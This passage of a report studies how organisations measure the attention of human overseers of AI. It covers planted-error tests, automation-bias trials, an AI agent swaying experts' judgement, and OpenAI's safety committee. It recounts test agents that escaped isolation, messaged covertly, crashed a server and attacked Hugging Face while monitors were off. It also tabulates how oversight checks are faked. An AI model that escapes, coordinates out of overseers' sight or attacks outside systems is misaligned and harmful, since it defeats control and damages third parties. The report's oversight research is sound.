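| Fourth | 0% | 58% |

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy there is also their hit rate. They rejected 58%, whereas tossing a coin would have rejected half on average. The block has no false-alarm rate because it contained no correct recommendations. In the first block, accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%. The physicians averaged 81%, so they must have overruled at least one in ten of the correct recommendations.

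Half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. Psychologists call this "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think about the case before they see advice. It did not improve performance in this trial, although it should protect against automation bias. In the last block, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

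If the physicians had been unable to judge the recordings, or had grown tired and stopped listening, their first answers should have become less accurate. The accuracy of those answers did not fall significantly, even in the last block, where the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording. Accuracy declined only after the physicians saw the AI's recommendation, when some of them abandoned correct answers.

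This happened because the physicians lacked knowledge about the system, not because they were inattentive or unable to judge heart sounds. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. In the group that answered first, confidence in their own judgement fell faster than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

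More training in heart sounds would probably do little to help a physician in this position, but a warning that the system had started to fail might help more. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor a system's outputs across many patients, because an individual physician sees too few cases to notice a change.

The results come from a small laboratory study, and 18 of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to notice, but a working physician would have more ways to check a doubtful result.

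The trial's method would be useful elsewhere. Anthropic's experiment could not show whether the 910 people who approved a dangerous command had failed to read it, failed to understand it, or trusted Claude Code to know better. The researchers could have distinguished the first two explanations by showing these people the command again and asking what it would do. They could have detected misplaced trust by having some testers rate each command before learning that the AI had proposed it.

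In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) uses the heart-sound trial to argue that executives who rely on human reviewers should plant known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set limits beyond which the machine must defer to a person. The first two steps would show how well the reviewers catch errors. The third is less convincing on this evidence, since the physicians already had the final decision and often deferred to the machine.

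### Five planted items for a small committee

Nobody can plant hundreds of errors in the work of a committee that decides on four model releases a year. But a handful is enough to tell a very poor reviewer from a good one. Suppose a tester plants five errors and a member passes by finding at least three. If the errors are equally hard to find, and finding one does not make the others easier, a member with hit rate *H* passes with this probability:

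P(3 or more) = 10H³(1 − H)² + 5H⁴(1 − H) + H⁵

| Member's true hit rate | Chance of finding three or more |
|---|---|
| 14% | 2% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

A member who catches 14% of errors, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment, would almost never pass, while one who catches 80% nearly always would. The test is much less useful for members in between, since one who catches half of all errors has an even chance of passing. It can also be unfair to good members. If all five members of a committee catch 80% of errors, there is still about a one in four chance that at least one fails, so a single failure is a reason to test a member again rather than dismiss them.

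More than one of the five errors can go in the same file. In a well-known test of peer review, researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the journal invited 607 reviewers, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors in a paper, or about 30%.

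A tester might plant errors in the file on a new AI model, such as a safety test run on an earlier version, a graph that does not match its table, or a conclusion that an appendix contradicts. The tester would tell members about these errors before the vote, so that nobody relies on false information in the decision.

Testers learn more from planting five errors in separate files than from planting all five in one, so they should spread them out even if this takes a year. An overseer who never opens the single file will miss every error, and one who has an unusually free weekend may find them all. Someone who finds a fatal flaw on page 10 may also reasonably stop reading and send the file back.

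Members should submit their comments separately before they meet. Five members who each catch 14% of errors would together catch about 53% if they worked independently, so a committee of poor readers can get a respectable combined score. If members have divided the file among themselves, the tester should judge each member on their own part. Some files should contain no planted errors, because otherwise a member who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

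Planted errors also do not test whether a member would vote against a release. A member who spots the mismatched graph in an exercise may keep quiet about a similar problem when the chief executive is in the room and a launch date is at stake. A complete fictitious proposal, like the one the GAO sent to the ethics boards, would test how members vote as well as how carefully they read. But it would be hard to arrange inside an AI company, where members usually know which models exist, and it would still not reproduce the pressure of a real launch.

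### Obvious plants, learning and lost trust

Some planted errors are much easier to notice than real ones, as the airport images show. A reviewer who catches every absurd error may still miss the plausible ones that cause most of the damage, so high scores can be seriously misleading. Low scores are still informative, because someone who misses a clearly dangerous command is unlikely to catch a subtle one. Testers can make high scores more informative by copying real faults that earlier reviewers missed. It also helps if reviewers can't tell the planted items from the rest, as in the mammogram study, where no radiologist reported recognising one.

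Reviewers may also learn what the tester tends to plant. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 trials that always contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials too, and raised hardly any false alarms.

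When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting one of them mainly helped them find that one. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at shapes resembling the planted target but did not inspect more of the display. If a company's planted errors are always commands that delete files, its reviewers may get better at noticing deletions but not at noticing a command that sends passwords to a stranger. Their rising scores would then overstate their general vigilance.

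Regularly changing the kind of error should help, as should reserving some kinds for occasional use. A company might even welcome the learning effect if it knew which faults to expect. But planted errors may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

The remaining objection is that planted errors deceive reviewers, which can damage trust between them and their employers. Reviewers may feel spied on, or waste time hunting for traps. Worse, a reviewer who finds a real danger may assume it is a test and not report it.

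The ethics board that gave approval was Coast IRB, a Colorado company, according to ProPublica. Medical Device Daily reports that Coast described itself as the target of an apparent sting operation that used false credentials and clinical data. A board that has always dealt with honest applicants could hardly be expected to suspect a forged medical licence, and the other two boards did not suspect it either. The forgery does not excuse the approval, however, because anyone reading the file could have noticed that the animal test results were missing. Coast later conceded that the test had exposed vulnerabilities in its system.

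Testers can avoid much of the deception by asking for consent in advance. The radiologists had all agreed to take part in a study, and they still didn't recognise the planted cases. An employer can tell reviewers that some items will be tests without revealing which ones or when. Reviewers should treat every fault as real until told otherwise, and the tester should tell them which faults were planted soon after they respond. The employer must also ensure that a test item cannot do harm if a reviewer approves it, as Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen.

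Trust also depends on what happens to people who fail. Retraining, as at the airports, gives them less reason to resent the tests than dismissal would. For a board, who plants the errors matters even more. Directors may stop believing anything they hear from managers who sometimes put false figures in the files. An outside auditor could run the test instead, with the board's agreement and without telling the managers which members missed which errors.

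## How the measures can be gamed and combined

An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers are paying attention could track their workload, attendance, review times, questions, votes and success with planted errors. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Nominal oversight gives false assurance.
2. Some indicators separate nominal oversight from genuine scrutiny.
3. Overseers cannot cheaply fake those indicators.
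4. Measuring overseers does not itself damage the oversight.

If all four are true, anyone who relies on human overseers has good reason to measure their attention.

The first premise is true only if somebody relies on the oversight. A bank manager who knows nobody reads the loan refusals can add another safeguard, but an applicant or regulator who sees a signature will probably assume somebody checked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers can be misled too, because they use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may produce more plans that are easy to skim. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it.

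Weak oversight can be better than none. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would be worth having if it had no downsides. Such oversight does harm when an organisation treats it as a reliable barrier and therefore leaves out other safeguards.

The evidence for the second premise is uneven. Submitting a planted study distinguished careful ethics boards from a careless one, and review times of about a second can prove that nobody opened the files. There is much less evidence that counts of questions and dissenting votes are good indicators. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticizes most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on proxy measures in artificial checking tasks. An indicator that works in a one-hour experiment may therefore work less well for overseers who have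 been in the job for a year.

### Goodhart's law and rituals of checking

The third and fourth premises are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to steer the economy.

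Review time is a useful sign of care as long as reviewers aren't rewarded for it. If an employer pays a bonus for spending at least two minutes on each item, careless reviewers can leave items open for two minutes without reading them, and the average time becomes a poor measure of care.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued that audits often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and reassure outsiders without telling them much. He distinguished two ways this can go wrong. In "decoupling", the organisation keeps the auditors busy with paperwork that has little to do with the work. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work, because people start doing whatever the auditors can check. A committee's neat record of questions for its auditor may be decoupled from its real decisions. If its members stop raising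 vague but important worries because these don't fit the form, the audit has colonised the committee, and the fourth premise is false.

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why organisations might not mind decoupling. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy and resources by having them. If a structure gets in the way of daily work, managers can keep it for show and let the work go on as before. They also tend to avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap. On this theory, a company might set up an AI oversight committee because investors expect one. It might then publish the committee's attendance figures but refuse to let anyone plant errors in its files.

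These theories are a good reason to ask, before relying on an indicator, how an overseer would fake it. They do not prove that any particular committee is a ritual, because a company may adopt a committee for appearances and find that its members take the job seriously.

| Indicator | What a bad value rules out | What a good value leaves open | Cheapest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available per item | A proper check of every item | Whether the overseer used the hours | Leave private commitments off the list |
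| Attendance | Questioning the presenters at a missed meeting | Whether the member had read the file | Join the video call and answer email |
| Time spent per item | A proper check, if the log captures all the work | Whether the overseer was reading | Leave the item open |
| Questions and follow-up | Little, since the file may have been complete | Whether any answer could have changed the vote | Have an AI system draft the questions |
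| Written reasons | Little, except that someone can reconstruct the decision | Whether the reasons led to the decision | Have an AI system draft the reasons |
| Overrides or rejections | A high hit rate, if many items are known to be faulty | Whether the overseer rejected the right items | Reject a few at random |
| Dissent | Nothing on its own | Whether the vote depended on the proposal | Vote against something that will pass anyway |
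| Planted errors | A high hit rate on that kind of fault | Other faults, and behaviour under pressure | Learn what the tester usually plants, or get a tip-off |

Most of the faking methods in the table take a few seconds. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, as long as the tester varies the errors and keeps them secret.

### Directors who prepare with AI

Until recently, someone who wanted to fake a good question about a 400-page file had to read some of it or get a colleague to help. An AI system can now summarise the file, suggest questions that cite page numbers, and draft convincing reasons for either decision.

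Many directors already use AI for board work. Diligent, which sells board software, reports on a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, in which 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Roughly 30% had used it to summarise board papers or meeting materials, and 45% to prepare for discussions or compare the company with others. OnBoard (2026), another vendor, surveyed 531 governance professionals and puts the share of directors using AI at 92%. OnBoard's *Why Directors Running the Most AI Tools Have the Biggest Problem* reports that 54% of directors who use AI have it summarise board papers, which would be about half of all directors.

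Both companies benefit from the impression that every board needs AI software. However, Kragh (2026) reports similar results in *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*. In a survey of 777 Norwegian board members by a university research centre and two companies, three in four used AI in some form.

Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*, surveyed 106 companies for the consulting firm Deloitte and found that most respondents were unsure whether their directors used AI for board work. Boards that did use it mainly had it review reports, summarise materials, prepare questions and identify topics for discussion. A company that doesn't know whether its directors use AI can hardly tell which of their questions came from reading the board materials.

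All of these figures measure use, and a director who reads a summary may also read the whole file. The Irish Examiner reports that 76% of directors in an Irish survey thought AI summaries should supplement, not replace, their own reading of board papers. Only 6% thought they could rely on the summaries. Directors may report better habits than they have.

Banning AI would probably not solve the problem. *Peer review in the age of machines* cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in which over half had used AI when reviewing manuscripts, often against publishers' rules on uploading unpublished work. A ban for directors would be just as hard to enforce, because they prepare at home on their own devices.

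### Can AI make overseers more attentive?

There are good reasons to let overseers use AI. If a committee member has time to read only half of a release file, a good summary can help them choose which half, and a search tool can find the appendix that contradicts the conclusion. Nearly four in five of the Norwegian AI users said they saved time on preparation, which they could spend on the difficult parts.

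Staff can use AI to save directors' attention too. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports a suggestion that company secretaries use it to shorten long papers and plan agendas that leave enough time for the most important business. In Diligent's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), a consultant describes a client whose board uses AI to find trends and anomalies, and so can challenge managers' account of the risks. This would make part-time boards less dependent on managers, but it is one consultant's anecdote. In the same report's survey, 40% of directors said their boards did not use AI-powered technology to oversee risks and strategy.

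Whether AI helps probably depends on how much the overseer already knows. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals the same data-science test and the same AI agent. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less of the test. The sample is small, but the result suggests a risk for committee members without technical training, who have the most to gain from an AI summary and are least able to notice what is wrong with it.

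A reviewer could also paste every item into an AI system and reject whatever it flags, which might produce an excellent score on planted errors. That is useful if the organisation only wants to catch more faults, though it could run the same check itself without paying a reviewer. An organisation that wants a judgement independent of AI would not be getting one, despite the high score. A tester can check for this by planting faults that automated checks have already missed.

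### Experts who adopted an AI agent's view

People can also adopt an AI system's reasoning without meaning to fake anything. Anthropic studied this in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialise in inferring cause and effect from data.

Each analyst used Claude Code to study data on a fictitious farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end a programme that advised farms. The task took about an hour, according to the German trade site KIberblick in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The analysts had to make four methodological choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent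 would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, with instructions to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had had no influence. KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a position switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

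The trial is strong evidence against treating written reasons as proof of independent judgement. The analysts' reasons would have looked competent to an auditor, and many of the analysts would have described them as their own. The trial does not show that these analysts would have approved a faulty analysis, because neither option was wrong. Their deference may even have been sensible where they had no strong view.

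Even before AI agents existed, people could not reliably report what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents manipulated listing prices. The estate agents' valuations followed these prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted the influence, while the estate agents largely denied it.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Its lean on that question moved recommendations by about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An overseer who approves only the last step of an analysis may therefore have little left to decide.

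The researchers had told the agent to take sides, the data were synthetic, and the analysts did not know farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agent without such instructions might push less hard, but it would still favor some options. KIberblick describes a separate check in which an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If all five members of a safety committee prepare with the same model, they may agree only because they used the same model. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the study, says the researchers warned of such false consensus, including in AI safety reviews.

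The same report contains the best argument for AI assistance. Serious flaws in method or coding affected 55% of analyses done without AI and only 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the analysts' judgement also became less independent of the agent. That trade-off is excellent for most employers, but much less attractive when the analyst's job is to give a second opinion on an AI system.

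### Measures for case reviewers

Case reviewers make enough decisions for statistics, so an employer can rely mainly on results and use the easily faked measures to explain them. A reasonable set would be:

- the time available for each item, compared with the time a fast expert needs to open and scan the documents
- which documents the reviewer opened
- the share of planted errors the reviewer rejects, including some that automated checks have missed
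- the share of items known to be sound that the reviewer rejects
- the number of faults a second person finds in a random sample of the reviewer's approvals
- for a small random sample, the reviewer's own answer before seeing the machine's.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording reviewers' own answers before they see the machine's, to prevent anchoring. This did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial, but it is still useful as a measurement.

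Planted errors must stay rare, so it takes time to collect enough results to tell one reviewer from another. Suppose an employer plants ten errors a month among 2,000 items. After two months, a reviewer who has caught 16 of 20 has a measured hit rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. After ten months, catching 80 of 100 would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%. An employer can therefore use monthly results to assess a team, but should wait most of a year before judging individuals.

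Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching how these measures change together. Reviewers' attention may be fading if their review times fall while their approval rate stays the same, or if they stop asking for information when the stakes rise. These patterns should prompt a closer look, because shorter review times might only mean reviewers have learned where to find things.

### Measures for review bodies

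A committee with 20 decisions a year needs richer evidence about each one:

- when members received the file, and how many hours they had before the vote
- each member's written comments, submitted separately before the meeting, with a note on how the member used AI
- requests for information, the answers, and any follow-up
- the differences between the proposal staff first submitted and the one the committee approved
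- at least five planted errors a year, spread over several files and scored for each member
- after some of the votes, a ten-minute conversation between each member and an outside examiner.

In the conversation, with no notes or computer in the room, the examiner would ask the member which evidence was weakest, what would have changed their vote, and what the best argument for another decision was. Someone who has only skimmed an AI summary will struggle with the second or third follow-up question. But a member who has studied an AI briefing carefully may do well. The analysts in Anthropic's trial remembered most of their decisions accurately, so a member who remembers a decision well may still have adopted the AI's judgement.

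A committee could borrow Anthropic's method to detect that. For some decisions, a random half of the members would receive a briefing that starts with the case for release, and the rest would receive one with the same facts that starts with the case against. If votes regularly depended on which case came first, the members would not be weighing the file for themselves. Five members making 20 decisions a year would cast at most 100 votes, and votes on the same proposal are not independent, so only a large effect would show up. The members should agree to the experiment in advance and see both versions before a vote becomes final.

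### What to do when the signs conflict

Averaging the measures into one score makes cheating easier. A reviewer with full marks for attendance, time and questions who misses every planted error would score 75%. A colleague who scores 70% on all four measures would rank lower, despite being the only one of the two who catches errors.

Weighting the measures by two rules is more useful than averaging them. How an overseer handles faulty items should count for more than how busy they look, and measures that are hard to fake should count for more than ones that are easy to fake. An impossibly short review time is an exception to the first rule, since it can be conclusive on its own.

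Suppose a reviewer spends ten seconds per item and catches 90% of the planted errors. The errors may be too obvious, so the tester should plant some that can be found only by opening a second document. If the reviewer catches those too, the log may be missing some of the reviewer's work, or someone may be leaking the tests.

A reviewer who takes a long time and asks thoughtful questions but catches few planted errors is probably trying, so supervisors should re-examine the missed items before warning the reviewer about carelessness. If a reviewer does well on planted errors but an audit finds many real faults in the work they approved, the tests don't resemble the work. The audit deserves more trust because it covers the faults that actually occur.

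A committee that never dissents but often sends proposals back for changes is less worrying than one that asks many questions but never changes a decision because of the answers.

### Who checks the checkers

The person who plants the errors, audits the approvals and talks to committee members can also do the work superficially. A tester who wants good results can plant absurd errors that anyone would catch. Managers are poorly suited to this work because they often want the approvals. An outside auditor is better, but one chosen and paid by the company has a reason not to embarrass it.

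Making the first layer of auditing easy to repeat is a better solution than adding another layer of auditors, which would raise the same question again. Before each test, the tester could deposit the planted errors in a sealed file with a regulator or another independent body. Anyone with access could later open the file, judge how difficult the errors were and compare them with the published scores. The independent body could also occasionally plant its own errors without telling the tester, much as the GAO did with the ethics boards.

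Outsiders with a stake in the result can do some of the checking too. Shapira and colleagues recommend that courts broadly interpret shareholders' rights to inspect company records. This would help only with companies that have outside shareholders, and lawsuits usually come after the damage. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents", AI systems that would monitor for signs that human oversight is getting worse. These could process far more logs than a person, but if a company uses the same model to do the work and to monitor its reviewers, a blind spot in that model may affect both.

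The fourth premise depends largely on these arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. Overseers have a strong reason to game the measures if a bad score can lose them a bonus, and less reason if it leads to a break, a smaller workload or retraining. It makes sense, then, to use individual results mainly for support and to reserve penalties for clear cases, such as signing thousands of decisions without opening a file.

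### Would less to review help more than measurement?

Critics of this approach say that overseers fail mainly because of their workload and how others designed the job. A reviewer who gets 720 items in six hours has 30 seconds for each, and measuring that reviewer will only confirm that this is too little time.

Shapira and colleagues propose fewer duties for boards. They want regulators to tell companies how to behave but to stop specifying who inside the company must supervise that behavior. They also want judges to reserve directors' oversight duties for highly important matters. Each new duty seems reasonable on its own, but together they crowd out subjects such as long-term strategy and systemic risk.

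This advice is persuasive for a food company whose board has to approve a dozen compliance policies, but it is harder to apply to AI safety. A regulator can let the company decide who checks the ice cream if there is a clear limit on listeria. Many risks from advanced AI have no comparable agreed limit, so regulators have more reason to ask who made the judgement. An AI developer could still follow the advice by taking other work away from its safety committee.

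Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of AI agents. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency in which they have to take over. Among other things, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that:

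- agents group related actions so that a person can judge them together
- people regularly do the underlying task without AI
- organisations rotate staff and enforce breaks
- nobody who benefits from an approval has to decide on it.

They propose these alongside monitoring and planted errors, so their view is only partly an alternative to measurement. Much of the support for their list comes from older research on automation and human-computer interaction, and some of the proposals are new. Users may also resist the extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like a system less when it reduces overreliance.

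Anthropic replaced most routine approvals in Claude Code with an automated check. According to 量子位's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese report on the change, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had by June 2026 written their own rules to let some shell commands skip the old approval prompts. About half of these users had rules that allowed any command or came close to it, so they had effectively stopped overseeing the agent.

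Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the result of the experiment with planted commands, but less strongly than it seems to, because users chose which mode to work in and the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model also rated the severity of the harm, which further weakens the evidence.

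Automated checks cannot decide whether the acceptable level of risk is set too high. The people who decide this will still need time and independence, and removing the routine prompts could give them more of both.

The most fundamental objection is that people are unable to perform the oversight that policies expect of them. Ben Green reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. He concluded that the policies therefore give governments cover to use flawed algorithms and shift responsibility to the staff who operate them. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification before the agency goes ahead.

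Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to run its planted errors in a trial and could not use the system if reviewers missed most of them. Measuring attention after a system is in use leaves the public exposed until the results are in, and an agency that has already bought the software will be reluctant to act on bad results.

Measurement is still necessary under his argument, because an agency cannot show that oversight works without testing it. Anthropic, too, could justify its automated check only because it had measured how badly people did. But a trial of whether people can do the job is different from permanent surveillance of those who do it. If nobody in the trial can catch the faults, the organisation has no reason to keep scoring individual reviewers, and should change the job or not use the system.

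## What outsiders can tell about an AI company's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a good test of the indicators because two American attorneys general have set out its powers in writing and its chair has testified under oath about its work. The public record covers the committee's powers much better than its actual work.

### What the committee can do

OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in May 2024 and asked for its first recommendations within 90 days. OpenAI (2024) listed Sam Altman, the chief executive, among the original members. Fortune (2024) reported that he left that September, when the committee also gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

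OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object, subject to conditions. Under the conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the safety committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

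A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) adds that the committee will have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On paper, the committee can therefore change what the company does. But the memorandum defines the right as "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, without explaining what that practice was. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, wants OpenAI to publish the relevant text of the two documents that contain the details, a contract and a board resolution of September 2024. Until it does, outsiders know that the committee can stop a release, but not whether managers need its approval for a dangerous internal test.

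OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, gives the committee a smaller role. Material changes to the framework go to the committee "for oversight", which may mean less than approval. For EU purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk.

### Who sits on it

After Altman left, the members were Zico Kolter (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2025) still counted four members in November 2025. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training AI models on human feedback, joined in September 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left.

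Counting company board seats would miss most of their other work. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and led its machine learning department when he joined OpenAI's board, according to OpenAI. Christiano founded a research organisation and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government job he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That reduces the conflict of interest, but outsiders can't tell from it how many hours he has for the committee.

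Not For Private Gain points out that D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. A customer might want new models quickly, or want them to be safe and reliable, so this is a reason to ask how he handles the conflict rather than evidence that he votes badly.

In early September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two attorneys general had required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and Christiano appears to be that person. According to the foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. His observer role satisfies Delaware's wording. But California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano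 was not a director when OpenAI signed it. Read strictly, the clause could mean that one of the existing directors should have left the company's board, though the attorney general may well read it more generously.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, who would matter to part-time members with long technical files to read. The California memorandum obliges the company to provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit's directors could therefore correct a shortage of staff. But employees on loan from the company might have to criticise colleagues they will later work for again.

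### What it receives and how often it meets

There seems to be no public record of how often the committee meets, who attends, or how long members have a file before they decide, so outsiders cannot calculate how many hours members have to review each release. The lack of a record is not evidence of inattention, because the committee may meet every week and many diligent private committees publish nothing about their meetings.

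A stock market listing would probably not tell outsiders much more about the committee. OpenAI is reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. The American rule on attendance would then cover the directors of the listed company, OpenAI Group. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so its meetings would presumably not count. Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the company, so they would not appear in the attendance figures.

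Outsiders know more about what the committee reads. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model the company had just released. It said the committee would continue to receive technical assessments of current and future models, and reports on how models behave after release. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the committee's chair may also attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get.

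These arrangements give the committee plenty to read, but nearly all of it comes from the people it oversees. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any minutes, votes or list of decisions that would show what members did with it.

### Two formal delays

In October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the critic Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. A few days later, Kolter declined to tell Fortune whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

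Kolter answered the question in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that "many other times" its requests for information or more data before the final review had ended up delaying a model. He also said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

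Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee scrutinises releases, because requests that delay a product are hard to fake. He was describing his own committee, but he was under oath and the other side had good reason to challenge him.

In his testimony, he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, what was wrong with them, or how many releases the committee reviewed in total. Two formal delays in ten reviews would suggest a demanding committee or poor proposals, while two in a hundred would be hard to interpret. The lack of resistance is also ambiguous, because managers may respect the committee or the delays may have been too short to bother anyone.

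Weissman's argument looks weaker after the testimony, because the committee had been using its powers without outsiders knowing. But some or all of the delays may have come after he spoke, in which case he was right at the time.

A company may announce a delay that its safety committee did not cause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back parts of the development and release of Astra, its first model with what it classes as critical cyber capabilities. The post does not mention the committee. A Chinese technology report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), describes the committee as having the final say on Astra's release but does not explain how it used that power. The members may have insisted on the delay, or managers may have decided on it before the committee had to.

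### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain assembled the following dates from OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
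| 12 May | Agents begin to exchange messages on an improvised message board |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairing the server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models did it |

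To judge the committee's part in this, outsiders would need another column showing when its members heard of each event. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation. As of September, Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had told the members about the earlier escapes or whether they had any say in restarting the tests.

If members heard about the message board in May and asked no questions, they seriously failed to scrutinize the company. If nobody told them until July, the reporting rules are mainly at fault, although the committee could have demanded better rules in advance. Outsiders could not tell which of these happened. A record of delayed releases would not help them, because the agents escaped during testing, before there was a release for the committee to approve.

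OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes in some detail how the company combines alignment training, isolated test environments, monitoring, and safeguards that block harmful use. But a description of safeguards doesn't establish that they were running. In March 2026, OpenAI had described how it monitored coding agents inside the company. It later acknowledged that the monitors that read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An attentive overseer would have asked for evidence that the monitors were running during the most dangerous tests, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone on the committee did.

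There is also a dispute about who prepares such evidence. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) argues that after the change no single team had a complete view of the risks. If that is right, committee members would have to combine the separate assessments themselves, which takes more time and expertise than reading one report.

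### What OpenAI's earlier board did not know

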